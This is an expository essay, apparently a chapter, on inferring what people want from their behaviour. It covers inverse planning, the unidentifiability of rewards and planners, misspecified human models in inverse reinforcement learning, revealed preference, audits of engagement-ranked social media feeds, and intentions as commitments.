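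The form of a goal affects which actions an observer considers mistakes. Molinaro and Collins describe experiments in which children fetched objects efficiently when simply asked to, but added unnecessary steps, such as following patterns on the floor, when asked to do it playfully. Inverse planning would infer a low β for the playful children if the candidate goals were only destinations, but would rate them as quite efficient if the candidates included "get there by following the pattern".

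Programs are so flexible that every behaviour has one that fits it exactly, such as "walk precisely this route". This raises the problem of Dennett's lectern again, and the same remedies apply.

### Goals that are not on the list

Nearly all of these experiments gave the observer a short list of goals, and Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the goals on that list. If Maya is going to post a letter, which is not on the list, and the postbox is to the left, the calculation at the fork still gives coffee a probability of 88%.

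A simple precaution is to add "something else" to the list and assume that someone with an unknown goal is equally likely to turn either way. With equal priors and β = 1, coffee is 59% likely after one left turn, and "something else" is 33% likely. If Maya goes left at one fork and right at the next identical one, "something else" rises to 54%. The observer then has some reason to think the list is inadequate, but still doesn't know what to add to it.

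Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, studied how people come up with candidate goals. They used the lettered blocks again but told 100 participants only that the goal was an English word of three to eight letters. Depending on the blocks, there were between 145 and 807 possible words. In their model, the observer thinks of a few words that would complete what is on the table, then uses inverse planning to rule out those that don't fit the moves. For example, when someone puts *i* on top of *nk*, "pink" comes to mind. If they then put *t* on top of *p*, "pink" is still a natural way to complete *ink*, but the observer rules it out because someone spelling "pink" would not have covered the *p*.

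To keep easily imagined goals from getting an unfair advantage, the model gives each newly proposed goal the weight

w = P(goal, plans and actions) / Q(goal)

The numerator is the goal's prior probability multiplied by how well plans for reaching it explain the actions. The denominator, Q, is the probability that the goal would come to mind. A word that is twice as likely to come to mind gets half the weight each time it is proposed, so the bias toward such words cancels out over many proposals.

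With only a few proposals it doesn't cancel out, and people seem to work with only a few. The model matched people best when it kept two guesses at a time. Like them, it held on to misleading early guesses that an observer who considered every word would have dropped. Its overlap with people's guesses, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.33 to 0.36, compared with 0.31 for considering every word and 0.30 to 0.32 for word completion alone. These differences are small, and none of the three comes close to reproducing the spread of people's guesses.

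### Whether a language model's predictions and inferences agree

A language model can propose many plausible goals because it has learned from many descriptions of people doing things, but it may not connect goals to actions consistently. An inverse planner uses the same model of the person to predict actions from goals and to infer goals from actions, so its predictions and inferences have to be consistent with each other.

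*Large Language Models Show No Coherence Across Different Theory of Mind Tasks* (Muchovej, Lee and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a test that needs no human answers for comparison. John stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket fifty steps away. Each contains apples, oranges or both, and John has beliefs about the contents and likes or dislikes each fruit. The researchers asked GPT-4o which container John would go to, for every combination of contents, beliefs and desires. They applied Bayes' rule to those predictions to calculate what GPT-4o should infer from John's choice, and then asked it directly for that inference. For example, suppose a model predicts that John will take the nearest fruit he likes. If John leaves a box that he thinks holds oranges and walks to the basket, the model should infer that he dislikes oranges.

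The calculated and direct answers showed no positive correlation. In an equivalent story about choosing between films, the correlation was 0.57 for desires but 0.03 for beliefs. GPT-4o passed a looser check more often. When the researchers fed its inferences back in, it predicted the original action in the film story more than 80% of the time. This check is easy to pass because there were only two actions and many states of mind lead to each.

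The calculation treats all beliefs as equally likely beforehand, which may be unfair to GPT-4o. The model had information about what was really in the containers, and it would be sensible to assume that John probably did too. A consistent model that used this assumption would give different answers from the calculated ones. This could explain some of the poor results on beliefs, but it doesn't explain as well the results on desires or why GPT-4o answered the two equivalent stories differently. The version tested dates from May 2024, and far more capable models have replaced it, so the test is now of more interest than GPT-4o's score.

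### Goals people choose for themselves

Even an observer with a complete list of possible goals needs a prior, a view about what people tend to want. Psychologists know little about this because they usually tell participants what to aim for, as Molinaro and Collins point out.

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared 175 people with five language models in a game where players chose their own goals. On each of 144 trials, the player picked one of six potions to brew and then guessed its recipe, which had two or four ingredients in a fixed order. Some recipes shared hidden parts with others. Players earned nothing for learning the recipes, and the test at the end was a surprise.

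People got the recipe right on 40% of learning trials and 64% of test trials with the same potions. The entropy of their choices, a measure of variety, averaged 1.67, close to the maximum of ln 6 ≈ 1.79 for picking all six options equally often. Many tried possible recipes in order and, after finding several, went through the potions again as if rehearsing.

GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B were right more often than people during learning, but their accuracy dropped sharply in the test. They had tended to find one working recipe and keep brewing it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did poorly throughout. Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved most like people. It had a similar preference for easy potions and repeated itself about as often, but its choices were less varied. Asking models to reason step by step, or to act as a student in the experiment, helped little. When Molinaro and colleagues compared whole profiles of behaviour,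 the models' runs were further from the nearest person than people were from one another.

Centaur, which Binz and colleagues had fine-tuned on human choices, also differed from people. It learned less and switched potions more often. This is roughly what one would expect if most of the experiments in its training data gave participants a goal, since the data would then contain few examples of people choosing their own.

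One potion game cannot establish how people choose goals in general, and newer models may choose differently, although testing GPT-5.4 through the same screen the participants used did not change the conclusion. The game does show that inverse planning needs a prior over goals that changes as the person learns, and that listing more candidate goals would not remove this need. All six goals were known, but an observer who gave them equal priors on every trial would still have been wrong about people, who favoured easy potions, often stayed with the same one, and later returned to potions they had already mastered.

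The potion game is evidence against getting that prior by letting a language model choose goals and assuming that people would choose the same way, although choosing a goal for oneself is a different task from predicting someone else's choice. It is safer to use a language model to propose candidate goals for an inverse planner to check. If the model proposes some goals too often, the weighting formula can correct for that, given enough proposals and a sound prior from elsewhere, but it cannot correct for a goal that the model never proposes.

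## Why behaviour alone does not determine a person's goals

Inverse planning requires an assumption about how a person plans, like the one the observer at the fork made about Maya. But nobody knows exactly how she plans, so it would be better to infer her planner and her goals together. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that this is impossible from behaviour alone, however much of it is observed.

### The theorem

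A planner p turns a reward function R into a policy π, so p(R) = π. Suppose the observer knows Maya's whole policy from the start, so there is nothing left to learn by watching her. The theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π.

To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π for any R, so Maya's behaviour is compatible with her wanting coffee, wanting to avoid coffee, or wanting something unrelated to coffee. Her reward function is not *identifiable*, which means that no amount of behavioural data would determine it. A successor to Centaur that predicted behaviour perfectly would likewise capture π without determining R.

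An assistant that cannot tell whether Maya's reward function is R or −R has no safe choice either. Suppose that, under R, the best possible conduct scores 1, the worst scores −1, and the assistant's scores x. The assistant falls short of the best by 1 − x if her reward function is R, and by 1 + x if it is −R. These shortfalls add up to 2, so one of them must be at least 1, which is half the largest possible shortfall.

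### Degenerate accounts of Maya

Suppose Maya usually goes to one café but goes to another when she knows the first one's coffee machine is broken. The natural account is that she wants coffee and plans sensibly. Armstrong and Mindermann show how to build three other accounts, which they call degenerate.

| Account | Reward function | Planner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensible | 1 for a morning with coffee, 0 otherwise | Picks whatever leads to the most reward, given what she knows |
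| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Usual café, or another if the machine is broken, whatever the reward function |
| Greedy | 1 for doing exactly what she does in each situation, 0 for anything else | Picks the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Anti-greedy | −1 for doing exactly what she does, 0 for anything else | Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward |

All four accounts make the same forecast for every morning, but what an assistant should do depends on which one is right. If the indifferent account is right, Maya wants nothing and it doesn't matter what the assistant does. On the greedy account, she has never made a mistake. Even if she forgets to read the message about the broken machine and walks to the café, walking there was what she wanted. On the anti-greedy account, everything she does is a mistake, so the assistant would help her most by stopping her.

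Another account looks less artificial. It changes the sensible account in two ways, making coffee worth −1 instead of 1 and having the planner aim for the worst outcome. On this account, Maya hates coffee but plans very effectively to get it. When the machine breaks, she hurries to another café because going without coffee would be the better outcome, which her planner avoids. The interventions that distinguished coffee from friendship as her goal cannot distinguish this account from the sensible one.

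### Why preferring the simplest account does not help

The usual remedy for having too many hypotheses is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a hypothesis's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. The standard prior based on this measure halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit of program length.

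Their argument goes like this:

1. Take any planner and reward function that fit Maya, including the ones we would call correct.
2. A short program can apply the planner to the reward function and get her policy.
3. Another short program can turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs, for instance by adding "ignore the reward function" and a reward of 0.
4. So each degenerate pair is at most slightly longer than the correct one.

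If the correct pair takes 1,000,000 bits to describe and the conversions take 200, a degenerate pair takes at most 1,000,200. Flipping both signs adds even fewer bits, so simplicity barely distinguishes the coffee lover from the coffee hater.

This does not yet show that simplicity favours the degenerate pairs, because the shortest way to generate Maya's behaviour may be to write down her real goals and her real way of planning. The correct pair might then be simpler by those 200 bits, which is an enormous margin under the halving rule. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore conjecture that any account of Maya's goals and failings that people would accept as reasonable contains a great deal of information that is not in her policy. For example, in one experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and more so for chocolate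 than for wine. A reasonable account has to settle how much of each such effect is error. People from different cultures judge this differently, and one person's judgement may change with the order of the questions.

The conjecture is plausible, but it is about which account people would endorse. Someone who thinks, as Fodor did, that goals are representations in the head could reply that the correct pair is the one in Maya's brain, and that this pair may well be the shortest recipe for her behaviour.

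The argument also depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which the correct pair is the single symbol 0 and every other pair is very long. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude this by considering only "reasonable" languages, in which the conversions above are short, and they acknowledge that "reasonable" has no settled definition. Ordinary programming languages surely qualify. The English sentence "she wants coffee" is far shorter than a list of everything Maya does, but it is not a counterexample, because it relies on listeners already knowing how people who want coffee behave. A language that included this knowledge would also include the planner.

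### Ambiguities that more observation can remove

Inverse reinforcement learning has milder ambiguities, which arise even when the person is perfectly rational. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide them in two. *Representational* unidentifiability is mostly a matter of units. If one doubles all of Maya's rewards, or adds 5 to each, she will never act differently, so there is nothing to find out. (Nor can any experiment rule out a reward function that is the same everywhere.)

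*Experimental* unidentifiability arises when the situations observed so far have not given the person a reason to show a preference. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent in a maze always takes a shortest path to square x, and the path sometimes passes through square y. The agent may care only about x, or it may also value y slightly. Moving the walls shows which is true. In one maze the agent goes to y instead of x when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, so it must value y, and the distances indicate roughly how much.

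Amin and Singh proved that an experimenter who can rearrange the environment at will can recover an optimal agent's rewards as precisely as desired, apart from the choice of units. This takes few experiments, because the number grows only with the logarithm of the number of places. The experimenter first finds the best and worst places through direct choices, then offers a choice between each remaining place and a gamble on those two. Suppose the café is Maya's favourite place and the dentist's is her least favourite. If she is indifferent between going to the library for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of the café and a 30% chance of the dentist's, the library is worth 0.7 on a scale from 0 (the dentist's) to 1 (the café).

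But the proof requires an optimal agent. If Maya always aimed for the worst outcome, she would make the same choices in every maze as an optimal agent with the opposite values, and the experimenter would infer the reverse of what she values. Changing the environment can reveal her trade-offs only if we already know that she is trying to get what she values more.

### Charity and other assumptions about people

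Philosophers studied a version of this problem long before inverse reinforcement learning existed. In papers both called *Radical Interpretation*, Donald Davidson (1973) and David Lewis (1974) asked how to work out what a complete stranger thinks and means. Both relied on a *principle of charity*. Davidson argued that an interpreter has to treat the stranger as mostly right and mostly consistent, by the interpreter's own standards, because otherwise there would be no reason to credit the stranger with beliefs at all. Lewis also wanted the interpreter to attribute desires that would make sense for someone with the stranger's life.

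Charity about reasoning rules out the indifferent Maya, whose wants have no effect on what she does, and the coffee hater, who fails at everything she attempts. But it favours the greedy Maya, because she is perfectly rational. Excluding her requires Lewis's charity about desires, which assumes that people want things like coffee and company rather than to perform whatever action they are performing. Charity therefore relies on the interpreter to supply both a standard of good reasoning and a view of what is worth wanting.

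Wanting something seems to be at least partly a matter of being disposed to pursue it. On that view, a Maya who reliably seeks out coffee wants coffee, so the coffee hater was never a real possibility and the minus signs are just odd notation. But this adds a rule connecting R to behaviour that the theorem left out. An assistant built to maximise R needs that rule, because without it the assistant may take her coffee away.

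Armstrong and Mindermann call such rules *normative assumptions* and compare their theorem to Hume's point that one cannot derive an "ought" from an "is". They don't conclude that inferring goals is hopeless. People constantly judge each other's goals and mistakes and often agree, which Armstrong and Mindermann attribute to shared normative assumptions. They hope that a few simple assumptions would be enough, with the rest learned from data.

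The theorem allows planners no human could have, so knowing something about human psychology rules out the strangest accounts, but many others remain. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline anyway. The student probably underestimated the work, but an observer who attributed the behaviour to a strong preference for immediate rewards might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing. People have both biases, so restricting p to human planners will not decide between these explanations.

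### Learning the planner where the goal is known

If we know someone's goals in some tasks, we can learn how they plan there and use that to infer their goals elsewhere. Shah and colleagues tried this with simulated people moving around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares added or subtracted points. Some were short-sighted, some were overconfident, and some gave in to small rewards on the way to larger ones.

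A neural network learned the planner from 7,000 examples with known rewards, then inferred the rewards in 1,000 more. In a variant with no known rewards, the network first learned to imitate a rational agent, then adjusted its planner and its reward estimates together. Another variant, also without known rewards, skipped the imitation step. To score each method, Shah and colleagues computed the best plan for the inferred rewards and measured how much of the maximum real reward that plan earned. They also tested how well each method predicted the person's moves after the walls changed.

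| What the method relied on | Share of maximum reward | Moves predicted correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assuming the person is optimal | 67.0% | 54–62% |
| Assuming the person is noisily rational | 79.7% | 54–63% |
| Learning the planner from known goals | 89.5% | 55–63% |
| Learning everything, from a rational start | 86.4% | 56–64% |
| Learning everything, with no such start | 2.6% | 62–73% |

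(The rewards are averages over twelve kinds of simulated person, and the predictions are ranges.)

The method that predicted people's behaviour best learned almost nothing about what they wanted. Its planner and reward function evidently worked well together, but the network had probably learned its own encoding of rewards, which other planners could not use. The problem the theorem describes therefore extends beyond contrived planners, since it arose here in an ordinary training procedure that was trained only to predict behaviour.

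Known goals provide information that behaviour alone does not, but researchers need some way to know them. In a laboratory, they usually assume that participants want the money or want to do as they were asked. The method also assumes that people plan in the same way in new tasks, which Shah and colleagues call a strong assumption. When the simulated person was optimal, the network that had learned from known goals earned 86.9% of the maximum, compared with 98.1% for inference with an exact planner.

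### Speech, hesitation and the brain

Maya could also tell us what she wants, but in the theorem speech is another action in the policy, so the coffee hater will also say that she would love a coffee. Her words are evidence about her goals only if we assume that people mostly know what they want and report it honestly. That assumption is modest and usually safe. With it, people can tell us what they would want in situations that have never arisen, and which of their actions were mistakes, as when someone says "I forgot the machine was broken".

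Hesitation is also ambiguous. A long pause at the fork may mean that she values the two paths almost equally, or that she was looking at her phone. Pauses add data that a record of choices leaves out, but using them as evidence about value requires an assumption about how people decide.

The theorem concerns what can be inferred from a person's policy alone, so it does not cover evidence about the process inside their head. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with Alice, who holds a full house at poker and must call or fold against Bob. She may want to win the money, or she may want Bob and hope to flatter him by losing. The two reward functions are exact opposites for this hand, but she calls in either case. If she wants the money, she calls because she calculates from the cards that her chance of winning is above a half. If she wants Bob, she calls because his confident manner leads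 her to think he has the better hand and she will lose. Anyone who could read her program could tell which goal she had.

They could do so only if the quantity labelled "chance of winning" really is that. Brain activity has no labels, so researchers would have to establish what each pattern represents, as they would for any process model. Even then, they could not tell from the calculation alone whether the brain is scoring benefits or harms, because finding the highest of several numbers is equivalent to finding the lowest of their negatives. They would need other evidence, such as how the score relates to pleasure or to learning.

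### Mistakes and unlimited data

The AI researcher Paul Christiano made a related point in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. The "easy" problem is to infer a person's goals given unlimited computing power and unlimited data about what they do. It is still hard because a helpful system should be better than Maya at getting what she wants, so it has to know where her behaviour falls short. A perfect model of her behaviour would reproduce her mistakes without identifying them as mistakes.

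Inferring a person's goals therefore also requires a model of their mistakes, which better forecasts of behaviour do not supply. Unlimited records of the student would show exactly how often the papers were late, but not whether the student had misjudged the work or liked the late nights. Better forecasts do help once there is a model of mistakes, because a more accurate estimate of the person's policy then gives a more accurate estimate of their goals.

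### What a wrong assumption costs

Any manageable assumption about how people plan will be partly wrong, or *misspecified*. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors the standard assumptions can survive when the observer knows the person's whole policy. Assuming perfect rationality survives none. Assuming noisy rationality does better. It identifies the right best actions as long as the person takes the best action most often in every situation, whatever the pattern of slips. To recover how the person would rank every possible policy, including the bad ones, the person must really be noisily rational, though the observer may have the wrong β. (At the fork a wrong β did matter, because the observer saw only a turn or two and had fixed the value of each step in advance. With the whole policy known, a wrong β only rescales the rewards.)

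None of the standard assumptions survives an error about how steeply the person discounts the future, or about where actions lead. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, showed that even a tiny error of this sort can lead to a nearly unrelated reward function. A short calculation shows why. If someone discounts later rewards by γ, their behaviour stays the same when every move from a place s to a place s′ earns this much extra:

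γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Φ can assign any number to each place. Over a whole walk the extras cancel, apart from a fixed amount for the starting point. Suppose Maya's γ is 0.91 but the observer thinks it is 0.90, and let Φ be 1,000 at the flower shop and 0 everywhere else. The observer adds 900 for arriving at the shop, but with Maya's real γ the extras cancel only if the amount added is 910, so each visit carries a penalty of 10. If a coffee is worth 1, the observer could conclude that Maya hates the flower shop ten times as much as she loves coffee, and nothing she does would contradict that conclusion.

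This is a worst case. An observer who preferred reward functions with small rewards in few places would never assign a reward of 1,000 to a flower shop. Skalse and Abate note that excluding reward functions that do so might avoid the problem, as long as the true one is not excluded. But the errors themselves are realistic, because published estimates of how people discount the future vary a good deal.

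Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They also found a worst case, in which small changes to the person's behaviour, placed at exactly the actions the observer sees, ruin the inference. Under a further condition, however, they proved that the average squared error in the inferred reward is at most

(2/c) × D

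where D measures how far the assumed behaviour is from the real behaviour, and c is how strongly the condition holds. Roughly, the condition is that making an option more rewarding never puts off someone who already prefers it. If you like chocolate better than vanilla, even better chocolate should not send you to vanilla. Halving D then halves the limit on the error.

They tested this with ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The observer's estimate of where they were trying to land steadily improved as its model of them went from a near-perfect pilot towards one trained on these players.

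Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward function, which real data rarely provide. They also object that nobody knows how often the further condition holds. Both objections are fair, but I think much of the disagreement comes from how much the observer is trying to learn.

In Lunar Lander, the only unknown was one number, the position of the pad, so a slightly wrong model of the pilot could do little harm. Skalse and Abate's observer has to consider every possible reward function. Working out which of three cafés Maya is heading for is much closer to the Lunar Lander problem, while working out everything she cares about is closer to Skalse and Abate's.

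Inferring a person's goals with the wrong model of their biases can be worse than not inferring them at all. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) reports simulations in which an observer who treated systematically biased people as noisily rational sometimes ended up further from the truth than one who ignored their behaviour and kept the prior. But when the observer had the right model of the bias, biased people often revealed more about their goals than rational people did.

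In one simulation, a driver merged into traffic under one of four reward functions, which differed in how much the driver cared about speed. A far-sighted driver merged in much the same way under all four, but a short-sighted driver who cared enough about speed tried to overtake by going off the road.

| How many steps ahead the driver plans | Observer's loss (nats) |
| --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.690 |
| 5 | 0.824 |
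| 7 | 1.383 |

Guessing with equal probability among four reward functions gives a loss of 1.386, so the far-sighted driver's behaviour revealed almost nothing about its reward function. The observer needed to know that the driver was short-sighted, but in many of the other simulations a rough idea of the bias was enough. Knowing the kind of bias but not its strength still gave better inferences than assuming noisy rationality.

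Chan and colleagues used simulated people because testing real people would require knowing what those people actually wanted. The experimenters would have to infer this from what the participants did or said, and if they were wrong about the participants' biases, they would also be wrong about what the participants wanted.

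## When choices do not show what a person wants or intends

On Sunday, Maya decides to stop buying a pastry with her coffee because she wants to be fit for a long walk in June. On Tuesday the pastries are warm and she buys one. A model of Maya could be built to capture any of four things.

| | Maya on Tuesday | Where one might look for it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The choice she made | She bought a pastry | The till receipt |
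| Her desire of the moment | She wanted it | How quickly she reached for it |
| The intention she had settled on | To go without pastries | What she planned, and whether she reopened the question |
| The aim she would endorse on reflection | To be fit for the walk | What she says after thinking it over |

None of these guarantees the next. Maya might decide, on reflection, that Sunday's resolution was silly. Yet a single reward function often represents all of them except the choice. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticise AI researchers for using the word "reward" for desires, goals and intentions, which obscures the differences between them.

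### Sen's apple

Economists who work with *revealed preference* infer what people prefer from what they choose. This requires the choices to be consistent. One common condition is that removing an option the person did not choose should not change what they do choose.

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without looking at something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. In one of his examples, a dinner guest leaves the last apple in a basket but would have taken one if there had been two, so removing the apple the guest would not have taken reverses the choice. The guest's choices make sense because the guest likes apples but thinks it rude to take the last one. Someone who looked only at the choices could conclude that the guest prefers an apple to nothing and also nothing to an apple.

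In an older example from Luce and Raiffa, the choice depends on information rather than manners. A customer orders chicken when the menu offers only chicken and steak, but orders steak when it also lists frog's legs, presumably because a kitchen that serves frog's legs is likely to cook steak well.

The usual reply is that the guest's choices are consistent if we treat "taking the last apple" and "taking one of two apples" as different options. This is fair and often works, but the record of choices alone gives no reason to draw that distinction. If every change in the menu counted as a change in the options, no set of choices could violate the consistency condition. We know where to draw the distinction because we know about manners, which is more or less what Sen said.

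A defender of revealed preference can also say that economists only want to predict what people will buy. A grocer who knows how many apples dinner guests eat does not need to know why they eat them. But this defence does not justify treating the forecast as a guide to what the guests want.

### The inversion problem

We want to know a person's mental state, but the data record only behaviour, so we have to infer the first from the second. Kleinberg and colleagues call this an *inversion problem*. In their smart pantry example, the pantry kept ordering crisps that its owner was trying to limit, because its designers mistook what the owner ate for what the owner wanted.

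They compare behavioural data to sonar. A submarine's sonar measures how long a pulse of sound takes to return, which the commander uses to work out how far away an object is. If the echo takes two seconds and sound travels through the water at 1,500 metres per second, the object is 1,500 metres away, because the pulse has to travel there and back. Sending more pulses would measure the time more precisely, but it would not reveal the speed of sound, which has to come from physics and depends on the water's temperature, pressure and salinity.

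Programs that automate expert judgement have the same problem. Developers usually train a program to read X-rays by having it predict what radiologists said about past ones. But some studies suggest that radiologists make as many as 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the start. They may also wrongly expect a positive result after a run of clear X-rays. The program learns these errors as if they were expertise, and the better it predicts what radiologists say, the more closely it reproduces their errors. As far as Kleinberg and colleagues know, no such program accounts for fatigue, and developers typically don't record how long the radiologist had been working.

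The radiologist's case is easier because there is a fact about the patient's body, and what happens to the patient later may show who was right. No similar evidence would show whether the pantry's owner was mistaken to eat the crisps.

### Why more data does not help

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model this problem with a person scrolling through a feed. The platform in their model aims only to make its users happy, so its failures are not caused by greed.

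After each item, the reader still wants more with probability q. Otherwise they have had enough, and further items do them no good. But each item also has a probability p of being so tempting that the reader goes on to the next one without thinking, whether or not they have had enough. The average number of items in a session is then

1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

where the first term counts the items the reader wanted and the second counts the rest. Suppose that a wanted item is worth 6, and that the time spent on any item would have been worth 1 elsewhere. Each wanted item then brings a gain of 5 and each unwanted one a loss of 1.

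| | Absorbed reader | Hooked reader |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of still wanting more (q) | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Chance that an item pulls them on (p) | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Items they wanted | 10 | 2 |
| Items after they had had enough | 1 | 9 |
| Average session | 11 | 11 |
| Net benefit per session | 49 | 1 |

Because p and q affect session length in the same way, swapping them leaves the probability of every possible length unchanged, not just the average. Both readers also keep coming back, since both gain something. With a billion recorded sessions, a platform could forecast either reader's next session as well as anybody could, but the data still would not show which reader it was serving.

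If the platform made the hooked reader's feed slightly more tempting, raising p to 0.92, sessions would lengthen to 13.5 items on average, but each session would now leave the reader worse off by 1.5. The reader in this model foresees this and quits. Until then, the platform's figures would only have improved.

When more data of the same kind would not help, a different kind can. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest surveying a small sample of users about what they really value, learning how their answers relate to their behaviour, and applying the result to everyone else. Researchers can also compare quick behaviour, such as clicking, with more deliberate behaviour, such as writing a comment. If the two differ for some kind of post, people probably want it less than their clicks suggest.

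An imperfect correction can still help. Search engines improved when engineers allowed for people's habit of clicking whatever is near the top of the page, even though the engineers didn't fully understand what searchers were thinking.

### What audits of real feeds found

Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) tested whether algorithms trained on quick behaviour depart further from what people say they want in *Automating Automaticity*. They recruited 662 American Facebook users, who shared their screens over Zoom and rated how much they wanted to see the personal posts among the first 60 in their News Feed. Interviewers noted the apparent race of the person who had shared each post.

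Among posts that users wanted equally, News Feed ranked those by friends of the user's race 1.19 places higher. The users' own ratings showed no such favouritism. In India, where the team recruited 200 people and looked at religion instead of race, the gap was 1.11 places.

The team also audited People You May Know, which suggests new friends. People say they think harder about adding a friend than about reacting to a post, so the theory predicts less bias in friend suggestions, and the American audit detected none. The comparison is imperfect because the interviewers asked how familiar a suggested friend was, not how much the user wanted to see them, and because the two algorithms differ in other ways.

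The direct evidence that haste biases people's choices is mixed. In a laboratory experiment meant to isolate the effect of haste, 981 people chose films recommended by strangers whose names suggested their race and gender. People were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender belonged to their own group when they had plenty of time, and 3.1 points more likely when rushed. In a second experiment, with 753 white men, the effect was 0.8 points with plenty of time and 0.5 when rushed, and neither was distinguishable from zero. In both experiments, however, ranking algorithms trained on the rushed choices favoured the chooser's own group more than those trained on the unrushed choices.

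In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) ran a similar audit of Twitter with 806 users. For each user, they collected the ten tweets that the platform's engagement-based ranking would have shown first and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

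| Engagement ranking compared with most recent tweets | Difference (standard deviations) |
| --- | --- |
| How much users wanted such tweets, overall | +0.06 |
| How much users wanted such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |

Twitter had found in its own experiments that the engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site, so it was a success judged by what people did. But it made almost no difference overall to how well the site gave people what they said they wanted, and it did worse on this measure for politics.

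Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each person's twenty or so tweets by that person's own answers. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it dropped tweets from the other side. It contained less hostility towards the reader's own side and about as much towards the other side. Deliberate answers had removed a bias towards people's own race or religion on Facebook, but they seem to have strengthened a political bias on Twitter. Reflection therefore does not simply remove prejudice from people's impulsive choices, and some of their partisanship is apparently deliberate.

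In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults built their own news feeds. These had less in common with an engagement-maximising feed than randomly generated feeds did, so for these users predicted engagement was a worse guide than random selection. Unlike the re-ranked Twitter feeds, their feeds kept a similar amount of content from across the political divide.

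Results also depend on how people are asked what they want. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) built feeds from interviews about what people wanted to see. Participants preferred the interview-based feed 48% of the time and the baseline 29% of the time, and had no preference in the remaining cases. When people entered their wishes in a structured form instead, the result was close to a tie, at 33% to 28%.

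### Intentions as commitments

Surveys of this kind ask people what they want. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in the 1980s that no list of a person's desires settles what they intend. Maya can want to spend Saturday at the seaside and also want to spend it with a friend in the city, but she cannot sensibly intend both. Once she has decided to see her friend, she stops weighing the seaside and starts thinking about which train to take. Her intention rules out conflicting options, and she will not normally reconsider unless something changes.

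On this view, commitment is useful to creatures with limited time to think. It saves Maya from replanning her whole weekend every hour, and it lets her friend rely on her. It also lets her plan in outline, just as someone can decide to go to the next Olympics without having any plans for next week.

A story from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm shows another way that intention and desire can differ. Tom wants his uncle dead and intends to poison him. While driving to buy the poison, he accidentally runs over and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Tom gets the outcome he wanted without doing what he intended.

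Experimenters can test Bratman's view by checking whether people who have formed an intention sometimes stick with it after another option becomes better. A reward-maximiser should switch as soon as that happens, because it compares its options again at every step.

Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Intention beyond desire*, had 50 students steer a hungry character across a grid to either of two equally distant restaurants in as few steps as possible. The students knew that random drift would occasionally push the character off course. In the tenth and last round, the drift was planned. As soon as a student first moved towards one restaurant and away from the other, the program pushed the character back so that the other restaurant was closer.

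Of the 50 students, 35 still went to the restaurant they had first headed for. None of 50 simulated reward-maximisers did, even though the simulations included some random error. The result shows that people commit without any prompting, in a task that rewards them for not doing so. Persisting added only a step or two, however, so the result does not show how people behave when commitment carries a large penalty.

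In another experiment, 20 people came to a crossroads where one path led to only one of two restaurants and an equally short path kept both within reach. A reward-maximiser has no reason to prefer either path. When the crossroads came after four steps, people took the path to a single restaurant 86% of the time. An online replication found the same preference, though weaker, at 64%. When the crossroads came right at the start, online participants took that path only 34% of the time, so people preferred to keep their options open until they had time to settle on one.

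This persistence has other explanations. *Building momentum* explains it with a model in which the value people place on a goal carries over from one moment to the next, so they are slow to notice that the goal has become a poor choice. *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention* attributes it to people attending to their current goal at the expense of the alternatives. Either could explain why the students carried on after the drift. The crossroads result is harder to explain this way, because someone who had only grown fonder of one restaurant could reach it just as quickly by the open path.

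*For a science of layered mechanisms* objects that intentions are just goals that have passed certain tests and are ready to drive action, not a separate kind of mental state. That may be right, but it makes little difference to someone building a model, because either way the model has to represent a person's resistance to reconsidering what they intend to do.

Ignoring people's commitment to their intentions leads to wrong inferences about their desires. An observer who assumed that the students were reward-maximisers would see them walking to the farther of two restaurants and conclude that they liked it better, when they were going there because they had already set off for it. Ordinary observers seem to allow for this, since Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *People Expect Others to Plan with Consistency to Intention*, found that people expect others to stick to their intentions when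 their desires conflict.

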